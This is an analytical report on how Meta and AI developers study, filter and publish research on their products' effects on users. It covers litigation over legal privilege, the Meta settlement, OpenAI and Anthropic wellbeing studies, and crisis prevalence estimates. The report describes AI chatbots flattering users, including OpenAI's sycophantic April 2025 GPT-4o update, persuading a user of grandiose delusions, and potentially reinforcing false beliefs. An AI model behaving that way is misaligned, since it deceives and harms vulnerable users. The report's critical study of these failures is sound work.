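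On 15 January, three days after the federal order, a Los Angeles judge overseeing similar cases in the state courts ruled that privilege covers legal advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, provided that the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, quote the ruling in their brief supporting Meta, *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). Plaintiffs may tell a jury what the research was and that the company kept it from the public, but they may not see the legal advice behind those choices.

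Meta asked Williams to reconsider, and she refused. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reported her comment that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recast what the documents said. In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined Meta's request to intervene. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. Williams's order therefore stands, but the appeals court did not say that it was correct.

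These rulings partly support Sattizahn. Lawyers advised on the content of Meta's research, and at least one set of slides changed after they suggested edits. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that lawyers never edit results, although the edits may have changed only the wording of the slides.

The California approach works well for edited documents, since anyone can compare two drafts, but it works badly when a lawyer persuades a company not to run a study. In that case nobody has destroyed anything, and there is no earlier version to produce. On the Los Angeles judge's reasoning, the advice also stays confidential. Of the ways lawyers intervene in research, preventing a study deprives the public of the most information, and it is also one of the hardest to expose.

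### Would weaker privilege help?

In a brief, the Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association of online companies, argue that Williams's approach would do harm far beyond Meta. Companies constantly ask lawyers how to comply with complicated laws, and good answers often reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit. A lawyer might point out that a memo presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion, or warn a manager against writing "this is negligence" in her notes. The two groups cite a professional guide, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. All such advice makes an opponent's case a little harder to prove, so a judge could describe it as obscuring liability. The groups argue that if companies cannot predict which conversations will stay private, they will ask for less advice or censor what they write.

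The groups make a similar objection to Williams's second order, in which she called the documents direct evidence of a consumer fraud. Plaintiffs often accuse companies of fraud. If relevance to such an accusation were enough to remove the privilege, few accused companies could consult a lawyer in confidence.

They are right that "obscuring liability" is too broad a test. Careful review can also make research more accurate. The Instagram slide about "one in three teen girls" needed editing, and a lawyer worried about juries would have read it closely. But a statistician could also have corrected it, without any interest in making the finding sound milder.

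The argument is less persuasive as a defence of what Sattizahn described. Most of the brief's examples concern wording. It is much harder to see why the public should want to protect a lawyer's candid advice to avoid finding out whether a product is hurting people. The brief also predicts that companies will censor themselves if privilege becomes weaker, but by Sattizahn's account, Meta's researchers were already censoring themselves while Meta believed the privilege was secure.

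Removing the privilege might not reveal much more in future. The four documents exist because researchers wrote to each other about what lawyers had told them. Lawyers who have read Williams's order can give the same advice by telephone and ask researchers not to write it down.

### The verdicts and the settlement

In March 2026 Meta lost in two state courts. A New Mexico verdict against it was for $375 million. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million, Scientific American reported. New Mexico had obtained internal documents, including Zuckerberg's email, through discovery. The January ruling in Los Angeles had left plaintiffs free to comment on Meta's research and its decision not to publish. Appeals could still change either result. EPIC also mentions a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in a related New Mexico case that August.

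The states' case in Oakland never reached a verdict. The trial began on 18 August, and eight days later Meta settled with the attorneys general of nearly every state, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, of which Meta has guaranteed $12 billion.

Most of the remainder depends on Meta's rivals. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, explains that Meta will pay about $5.3 billion more only if Google and TikTok each contribute a similar amount and adopt daily time limits, a night-time block and better age checks. Zuckerberg complained in 2021 that Meta suffered for studying problems that its rivals ignored, and this condition protects Meta from having to act alone. But Google and TikTok could meet the condition without studying how their products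 affect users, because it covers restrictions on use.

Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, block their access overnight and silence notifications during school hours. It must also hide like counts from teenagers by default and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta's staff had worked on versions of those last two changes years earlier, in Project Daisy and the 2019 proposal on beauty filters. Internal research thus seems to have produced early versions of part of the remedy as well as evidence for the case, although Daisy had not made young users feel better.

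The terms that Bansal and Hendrix, EPIC and Calvert describe do not require Meta to study its effects on users or publish its findings. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal messages, but only as needed to assess whether the company is carrying out the agreement. The auditor can take concerns to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must correct any material weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

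So Meta could comply with every term of the settlement without anyone learning whether teenagers are sleeping better or feeling less anxious. The settlement could have included an inexpensive way to find out. If Meta introduced the new limits at different times for randomly chosen groups of teenagers, researchers could compare the groups before everyone had the same settings.

The agreement does force Meta to learn one thing about its users, their age group. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, and meet set accuracy standards.

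### Would a company that never looked have fared better?

After the March verdicts, some people argued that AI developers would learn to stop studying their users, because plaintiffs had used the written findings of Meta's own researchers against the company. The usual reply is that Meta got into trouble for hiding its findings and doing too little about them, not for doing the research.

The reply is right about the accusations. Calvert sorts the states' allegations into deceptive statements about risk, features that "induce compulsive use" in minors, and the collection of data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Running a survey is not an offence under any of these allegations. But companies still have an incentive not to do research, because a company cannot conceal or ignore a finding it never made. How much a company could have gained by not doing the research depends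 on the allegation.

The deception case would have been considerably weaker if the company had done no research. Its public statements could not have contradicted its own findings, and plaintiffs would have had no slides to set beside its reassurances. Still, under many US consumer-protection laws, a misleading claim can be unlawful even if the company believed it, and a company that calls its product safe without checking can say little in its defence.

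Avoiding research on users' wellbeing would have helped less with the claim about compulsive use, because a company that sells advertising will record how long people stay and test which features keep them there. Even if it never asks teenagers whether they are unhappy, its logs will show that many of them are scrolling at two in the morning.

Companies benefit most from not knowing their users' ages, because the federal law on children's data applies to a service aimed at the general public when the company actually knows that a user is under 13. Sattizahn wrote that Meta avoided collecting better information on age because it would probably have had to remove a large number of accounts, and that a research director had told him so explicitly. This may be why the states insisted on age checks, which make it much harder for a company not to know how old its users are.

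Negligence law is less forgiving of ignorance, because the standard is generally what a reasonably careful company would have known. Zuckerberg had accused YouTube of burying its head in the sand, and the Los Angeles jury found Google, YouTube's owner, negligent along with Meta. The verdict is only weak evidence that ignorance gives poor protection, since Google may have had plenty of its own research.

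The settlement is weak evidence for the opposite. Google and TikTok were not defendants in the states' case, and each would have to contribute less than half of what Meta has guaranteed. Meta's size and its two large apps may explain much of the difference, but Haugen's documents had also made Meta an obvious company to pursue.

A company's decision not to study its product's effects can also leave evidence. According to recently unredacted documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health. Some employees at a large company will propose such studies, and some of them will keep the emails that turned them down. To avoid leaving such evidence, a company would need staff who never raised the question, which is difficult once newspapers are covering it.

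A company that had never studied its products' effects on users would probably have faced a weaker case than Meta did, especially on deception and children's data. It would still have been open to claims about negligence and the design of its features. Meta may have chosen the worst position, since its researchers found problems, its managers restricted the findings, and plaintiffs obtained documents about both. This gives a developer that has already studied its users a good reason not to hide the results, but it gives one that hasn't much less reason to start.

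### The same demands reach AI developers

States sued OpenAI in October 2026. That month the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. A subpoena lets the agency demand documents before it decides whether to sue. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was seeking records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. If these cases develop as Meta's did, lawyers will also ask for any internal research on emotional reliance or users' moods.

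Unlike Meta, a chatbot developer holds a good deal of evidence before it commissions any research. Instagram had to run a survey to find out how many teenagers had received unwanted advances, but when someone tells a chatbot about a plan for suicide, the log already records it. A developer that chooses not to analyse its logs still has them, and the family of a user who died can ask a court for that person's conversations. The developer will then struggle to persuade a jury that it had no way of knowing. Storing logs for less time would reduce the risk and protect users' privacy, but a developer that deletes relevant logs when it can foresee a lawsuit risks a penalty for spoliation.

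OpenAI has also published the sort of figure that plaintiffs had to extract from Meta. Before discovery begins, plaintiffs can already quote its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The figure is strong evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem by 2025, so the company would struggle to claim ignorance of the general risk in a case about a later death. OpenAI's lawyers could respond that the company disclosed the risk itself, and that the same post reported an improvement in ChatGPT's replies. Publishing makes it harder for plaintiffs to accuse a developer of concealment, but it also sets a date after which they can ask why the developer did not do more.

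Lawyers who worked as Sattizahn described would have had little reason to stop that post, since it reported an uncomfortable number along with a fix. They would be much more likely to block a survey asking regular users whether they had become lonelier since they started talking to the chatbot. A bad result would be evidence of harm, and the developer might have no improvement to announce with it.

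## What AI developers have published about effects on their users

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies that included surveys of ChatGPT users about loneliness and dependence, which are close to the kind of survey a cautious lawyer would block. Some of the answers were unwelcome. Anthropic later published adverse findings of its own.

Most of what AI developers publish is about the chatbot rather than its users. In a model test, a chatbot answers a set of messages and graders score the replies, so no user has to take part. A study of people measures the users, for example by asking how lonely they are before and after a month with the product. Developers also analyse conversation logs, which come from real users but record only what those users typed. A chatbot could pass every model test and still be bad for someone who talks to it for six hours a day, because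 the harm might come from the amount of use even if each reply is kind and accurate.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a professional-sounding voice, or a warmer, more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss a personal topic each day, an impersonal topic each day, or anything they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

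The team avoided most of the mistakes that critics had attacked in Facebook's 2014 paper. Participants gave explicit consent and received $100, an ethics board approved the plan, and the researchers registered their main questions in advance. In the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to it.

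OpenAI's researchers had suspected that speech would affect people's feelings more than text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either of the chatbot's voices were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. The largest difference was about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The advantage faded among people who used the chatbot for longer, and long use of the professional voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than long use of text. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent.

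The main adverse finding was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot and reported more problematic use. These results are adjusted for each participant's scores at the start.

However, the researchers randomised the version and the topic but not the amount of time, and participants decided for themselves how far to go beyond five minutes. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day won't correct for that. Asking some participants for five minutes a day and others for thirty would have tested the effect of time directly.

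The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare versions of ChatGPT with each other but not with using no chatbot, the comparison most parents and doctors would want. Meta had tried to make that comparison in Project Mercury. On average, participants in the ChatGPT trial became a little less lonely and socialised a little less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Phang and colleagues list the missing group among the things they would change if they ran the study again.

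Several smaller problems make it hard to apply the results to the people who worry clinicians most:

- OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people, and fewer than two in five completed the study. Random assignment balances the groups that start a trial, not necessarily the groups that finish it.
- Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum. The heaviest user averaged less than 28.
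- The first measurements of dependence and problematic use came after a week of chatting, so the trial missed anything that changed in that week.
- Fang and colleagues describe the voice groups as restricted to voice, but Phang and colleagues say that those participants could still type, because of limitations of the platform. If many did, the real difference between voice and text may be larger than the trial found.

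The trial still has value, because few outsiders could have given a thousand people specially configured ChatGPT accounts and measured how long they used them. But its design is more useful to a company choosing between voices than to a public that wants to know whether chatbots make people lonely.

### A trial that took the chatbot away

In January 2026, Anthropic published a smaller trial that did include a group without AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used, then quizzed them on it. Half could use an AI assistant during the tasks. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. They also finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

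Because Shen and Tamkin randomised access to the assistant, they could conclude that AI help caused people to learn less in this setting. The OpenAI–MIT trial could not support that causal claim. Their study also provides some of the first direct evidence on loss of skills, or at least on failure to gain them. But the experiment was short and had few participants, and a quiz taken minutes after the task is weak evidence of how good a programmer someone will be in five years.

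The finding was unfavorable to Anthropic, which sells AI to programmers, but publishing it carried fairly little reputational risk. No one had been harmed, and Anthropic could tell customers how to avoid the problem, because participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

### Reading conversations by machine

The other half of the OpenAI–MIT project used OpenAI's own records. Phang and colleagues ran automated detectors over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, expressions of affection and the chatbot's use of pet names. No person read the conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

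Power users triggered the detectors more often, in some cases more than twice as often. But most of the roughly 6,000 power users studied in detail hardly ever triggered most of the detectors. Detections were concentrated in the top tenth, and a few people triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this group almost completely.

The team also followed these people over time. Most changed little, but a small number showed more emotional signs as the weeks passed and others showed fewer. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in the person's life had caused the change, because the company's records lack that information.

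The researchers also ran a survey and could link its 4,076 replies to usage. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, but the voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the people the survey was about could not answer it.

Press coverage of the two studies was mild. Despite its title, Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* said that OpenAI "deserves real credit" for publishing, and contrasted it with Meta, which by Platformer's account has done far less of this research since Frances Haugen's leak. Platformer quoted Phang as saying that the results were "correlations from a preliminary study", but went beyond the evidence when it said the research suggested that lonely people seek out chatbots. The correlation fits equally well with chatbot use making people lonelier.

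Platformer also wrongly reported that the conversations came from 4,076 people who had agreed to take part. That was the number of survey replies, and OpenAI had picked the users for the conversation analysis from its own records. The mistake made OpenAI look more careful about consent than it had been, so errors in coverage don't always hurt the company that publishes the research.

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, with people seeking things like relationship advice, coaching or comfort. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than one in ten of the supportive conversations, and people tended to sound slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell whether this change lasted, because it analyzed only single conversations.

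The low rate of resistance may mean that Claude respects people's choices or that it flatters them. The June report mostly treated it as respect, with exceptions where Claude refused dangerous requests.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of about 1.5 million Claude conversations. They searched for signs of what they called disempowerment, meaning that talking to Claude might leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgments that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. For example, Claude might reinforce a false belief by confirming a user's theory that strangers are persecuting them. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorted moral judgments in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Milder cases were far more common.

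Two of the team's findings were adverse. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, which is a problem for any company that uses ratings to improve its product. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not identify the cause. This trend came from conversations that users had chosen to rate, and those users may not be typical. Even so, it is a rare case of an AI developer publishing data that suggested an effect on users was getting worse over time.

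The analysis measures potential harm, which an automated grader judged from the text. A person may decide not to send an angry letter that Claude helped write, or may act on bad advice and never mention it to Claude again. Anthropic would have learned which was more common by surveying the same users later, although contacting people because a detector had classed them as deluded would raise obvious problems.

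### How many people are in crisis

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of serious trouble in a given week. The table converts each share into a number of people, first for the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, and then for one billion.

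| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At one billion users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.03% |

One billion is closer to ChatGPT's present number of users, but that column uses the 2025 rates, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they have changed. The three rows can also overlap, because one person can show more than one sign. At a billion users, the total could be anywhere from 1.5 million people, if everyone in the smaller groups is also in the largest, to 3.7 million, if nobody is in more than one group.

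OpenAI measured the 65% to 80% fall in substandard replies against that August's version of GPT-5. In the post, OpenAI does not report how common these replies had been in real use. A 65% fall could take them from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI did give absolute scores for tests that used deliberately difficult conversations. The new model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. ABC7 News took the remaining 9% to be how often ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help. OpenAI had warned that error rates on these tests are not representative of ordinary traffic, so the true rate was probably lower. A communications manager could reasonably conclude that people will remember the number from the hardest test a company publishes, and choose an easier test next time.

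### What moves the number

OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among its users depends on how the company defines such planning, how it detects it and the period it measures. Changing any of these changes the estimate, even if users have not changed.

The definition requires explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, so someone who tells ChatGPT they are tired of being alive might not meet it. The matching figure for messages is broader, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts as well as intent. Dividing one figure by the other therefore would not show how often suicidal users mention suicide.

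Emotional attachment is even harder to define. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A detector can analyze only the conversation, and a user who never mentions friends may still have many. Even trained clinicians often disagree in this area. OpenAI's experts agreed in 71% to 77% of cases when they judged whether the chatbot's replies were desirable, even though they could read each reply in full.

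Invented numbers can illustrate the detector's effect. Suppose that 1.5 million of a company's billion users are planning suicide, and that this number never changes. The company publishes the share of users that its detector flags.

| Detector | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Published rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catches 80% of cases, wrongly flags 0.03% of other users | 1.2 million | 0.3 million | 0.15% |
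| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.03% | 1.43 million | 0.3 million | 0.17% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 1.2 million | 0.1 million | 0.13% |

Both changes are improvements, but the first raises the estimate of the problem by 15% and the second lowers it by 13%. A company worried about bad publicity has a reason to prioritize the second, although removing false alarms is also good science. OpenAI's post does not state what share of real cases its detector catches or how often it raises a false alarm. With those two figures, outsiders could correct the estimate.

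The last choice is the period over which to count people. If 1.5 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly number must lie between 1.5 million, if they are the same people every week, and 78 million, if they are different people each week. A public-health official would plan differently for the two extremes. OpenAI could narrow this range, since Phang and colleagues had already linked conversations to the same accounts over several months.

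The companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI counted users per week, while Anthropic counted conversations. If a person asks Claude for help with spreadsheets in thirty conversations and talks about a divorce in one, only one of the thirty-one conversations is emotional, but a count of users who had an emotional conversation would include that person. The published percentages therefore don't show whether one chatbot has more troubled users than the other.

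### Why one estimate cannot show progress

Shortly before the October post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues around ChatGPT and would relax some of its restrictions. A single week's prevalence can't support or refute the claim of mitigation, because it might be half or double what it was in the spring.

Steven Adler, who once led product safety work at OpenAI, complained in the *New York Times* the day after the post came out that OpenAI had released its figures without any from previous months for comparison. He called on AI companies to report such measures on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish regular transparency reports on other subjects.

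A regular publication schedule would provide more data over time and make it harder for a company to withhold bad results unnoticed. When a company decides each time whether to publish, readers have to wonder whether it waited for a good month. If it has promised a figure every quarter, readers know the figure exists and can draw conclusions when it is missing. In Dye's model of disclosure, this knowledge prevents a company with bad news from passing as one with no news.

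OpenAI warned in its post that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones" because its tools change. This is a real difficulty, as the detector example shows, but statisticians deal with it all the time. When a government changes how it measures unemployment, it can run both methods for a while so that people can see how much of any jump comes from the new method. A developer could run its old and new detectors on the same month of conversations and publish both results. It could also apply the new detector to older conversations, if its privacy rules had let it keep them.

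Even a good series of measurements would not establish why the rate changed, but if the rate doubled, someone would at least have to investigate.

### Grading the replies

Most other publications are model tests. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is probably the health test that developers cite most. It contains 5,000 conversations, with criteria written by doctors for judging each reply. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used it in the documents that accompany new models. Clinicians in that study counted only 610 conversations that bear on mental health. A model could therefore be weak in psychiatry and still have an excellent overall score.

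OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, from September 2026, partly fixes this problem. OpenAI developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it publicly. Earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and caring for someone else. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item, reports that it has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 grading criteria.

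An open benchmark reduces the comparison penalty because rivals and their critics can run it too. In that respect, it is more useful to outsiders than a prevalence estimate that only OpenAI can produce. But a company that writes the test also decides what counts as a good answer. Because the conversations are synthetic, a good score shows only that the model behaves well in situations somebody thought to include.

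Outside evaluators mostly test replies too, as Transluce did with its simulated users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues criticize prevailing evaluations for measuring what AI systems can do and neglecting their effects on users. Their benchmark scores ten models across 48,540 conversations on whether they support things like learning and relationships. The models did worst at supporting users' learning, which fits with Anthropic's coding trial. But these conversations are also simulated, so the benchmark doesn't measure effects on real people.

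Developers have good reasons to prefer testing models to studying users. A test takes hours, needs nobody's consent, and lets a developer find a fault before release. The reply may matter a great deal to a suicidal user, and it would be wrong to wait for data on outcomes before fixing a chatbot that offers instructions for suicide.

Nobody has established how well the scores predict effects on users, and the OpenAI–MIT trial gives a reason for doubt. The warmer voice's replies contained more signs of emotion than the professional voice's, as the designers intended, but users did not clearly respond with more emotion. A test of the replies would have ranked the warmer voice as riskier, but by users' own reports, the professional voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use among people who talked for longest.

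Phang and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any measures of single interactions track a person's wellbeing over the longer term. Researchers could look for such measures by scoring the conversations of people who had agreed to a long study, then checking which scores predicted how those people were doing a year later. Until someone does this, a rise from 77% to 91% on a difficult test is good evidence that replies have improved but only indirect evidence that users are better off.

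### What OpenAI reported about teenagers

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reports that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

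These facts are about use, and they don't show whether teenagers who talk to ChatGPT are sleeping worse or seeing less of their friends. The average is the least informative number, because OpenAI's own researchers had found a year and a half earlier that the worrying signs were concentrated in a small group of very heavy users. The 2% figure is more relevant. If ten million teenagers used ChatGPT, to take an invented number, almost 200,000 of them could have spent three unbroken hours with it.

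OpenAI presented the response to break reminders as a sign that its measures were working, but the response shows that only if fewer teenagers would have stopped without the reminder. A conversation long enough to trigger a reminder may already be close to ending. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of long conversations and comparing how many stopped within five minutes. If 45% of the conversations without a reminder also stopped in that time, the reminder would be having almost no effect.

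A similar problem affects the finding that teenagers with access to ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version, sent more messages about education. OpenAI began introducing that version in August, just before most American schools went back. If the comparison was with the same teenagers earlier in the summer, homework would explain much of the increase. In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten teenage users turned to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That is probably true, but many of the same teenagers could also confide in it at night.

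The report came out on the same day as a critical test of the product by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that researchers tried more than 4,000 prompts. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that accounts can take hours to link, so much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

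It should be possible to settle this dispute over a safety feature by repeating the test and recording when the accounts were linked. OpenAI also has better evidence than either side has used in public. It knows how many conversations its systems flagged on real teenagers' linked accounts, and how many of those led to an alert.

### The companies with least to show

Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI do not seem to have published a trial like the one with MIT, or an estimate of how many of their chatbots' users show signs of crisis. This is hard to confirm, because a study can appear at an academic conference without anyone outside the field noticing. Google DeepMind has run experiments on whether its models can manipulate people's beliefs and choices, but these used recruited volunteers in staged conversations. They are therefore better evidence of what a model could do to someone than of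 how Google's Gemini app affects its users.

The gap is widest for companion chatbots. Platformer contrasts Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, which attract users who want an emotional connection, with ChatGPT, which is seen as a tool for work. People spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT, according to earlier research that Fang and colleagues cite. The OpenAI–MIT trial, the best developer-run trial of emotional effects, tested ChatGPT, which is designed mainly for purposes other than emotional connection, and 71.5% of its participants had never used a companion chatbot.

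Incentives could explain that. Anthropic was able to report that companionship and roleplay made up under 0.5% of conversations, and OpenAI that most people use ChatGPT as a tool. A company whose whole business is companionship has no similarly reassuring figure to report, and an adverse finding would apply to most of its customers. Small companies may also lack the money for a month-long trial. But Google and Meta can afford one, and Meta has already surveyed a quarter of a million people about their bad experiences in a single summer.

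OpenAI's openness also exposed it to the comparison penalty. After the October post, headlines linked ChatGPT with more than a million suicidal conversations a week. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on the MIT studies at OpenAI, told Platformer that the research was meant to "nudge the industry" towards taking wellbeing into account. Anthropic has since published work of this kind, but OpenAI's experience may have discouraged other developers from doing so.

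## How adverse findings are filtered inside AI developers

An adverse finding can disappear long before anyone at a company considers publishing it. Staff may never notice the problem, or managers may hear about it and trust other evidence more. Most of what outsiders know about these early stages concerns OpenAI, which has explained one of its own failures in detail and whose staff have talked to reporters.

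### Someone has to notice

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. They reported that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when users emailed Sam Altman and other executives to say that the chatbot understood them in a way no person ever had.

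*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words exchanged between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had persuaded that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages, so the company could probably have found some conversations like this one automatically. This doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag at the time.

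People also have to read what the tools find. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that trawls through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a "small team" that reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that can ban accounts. This confirms that OpenAI has few reviewers for one kind of case, but not that they fall behind. Such reviewers deal with one account at a time, so their work produces no findings about users in general unless someone counts what they see.

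### A warning that lost

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. To adjust a model's behaviour, OpenAI has it write many replies, scores them, and trains it to write more of the kind that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes probably weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

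Before launch, the update went through automated tests, safety checks and an A/B test with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the new version at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI's managers chose to launch an update that had good results, even though a few colleagues were uneasy about it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. By 2 May it had described the launch as "the wrong call".

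The good A/B results could not show that the testers were wrong, because the fault the testers suspected would itself have improved those results. Many people enjoy flattery, so a chatbot that flatters them will tend to get better ratings and more return visits. A direct test for flattery might have settled the question. OpenAI had none in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

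OpenAI's account differs in places from what unnamed employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| | OpenAI's account | Employees' account |
|---|---|---|
| What worried the testers | Tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing | Over-the-top validation; the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss flattery |
| What favoured the launch | Users in the A/B test liked the update | Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day |

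The accounts of the testers' worries are hard to reconcile if the Slack channel existed before the launch, as the article implies. The difference matters because a manager can dismiss a complaint about tone as a matter of taste, but a complaint about flattery is harder to dismiss because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it. A warning can lose much of its force if someone passes it on in milder terms.

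The accounts of the A/B test are compatible, since OpenAI acknowledges that such tests include data on usage patterns, but the employees also describe a commercial motive. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process, so the staff who studied the problem had no formal role in deciding whether to release a model that might worsen it.

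OpenAI's promise to block launches is probably the most important one, but outsiders can't easily check it because a blocked launch may leave no public trace. It would help if OpenAI published a yearly count of the launches it had delayed under this promise.

Restoring the earlier version did not remove the sycophancy. That version dated from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which would include it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August the company released a new default model, GPT-5, which validated users less.

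### What a researcher can do

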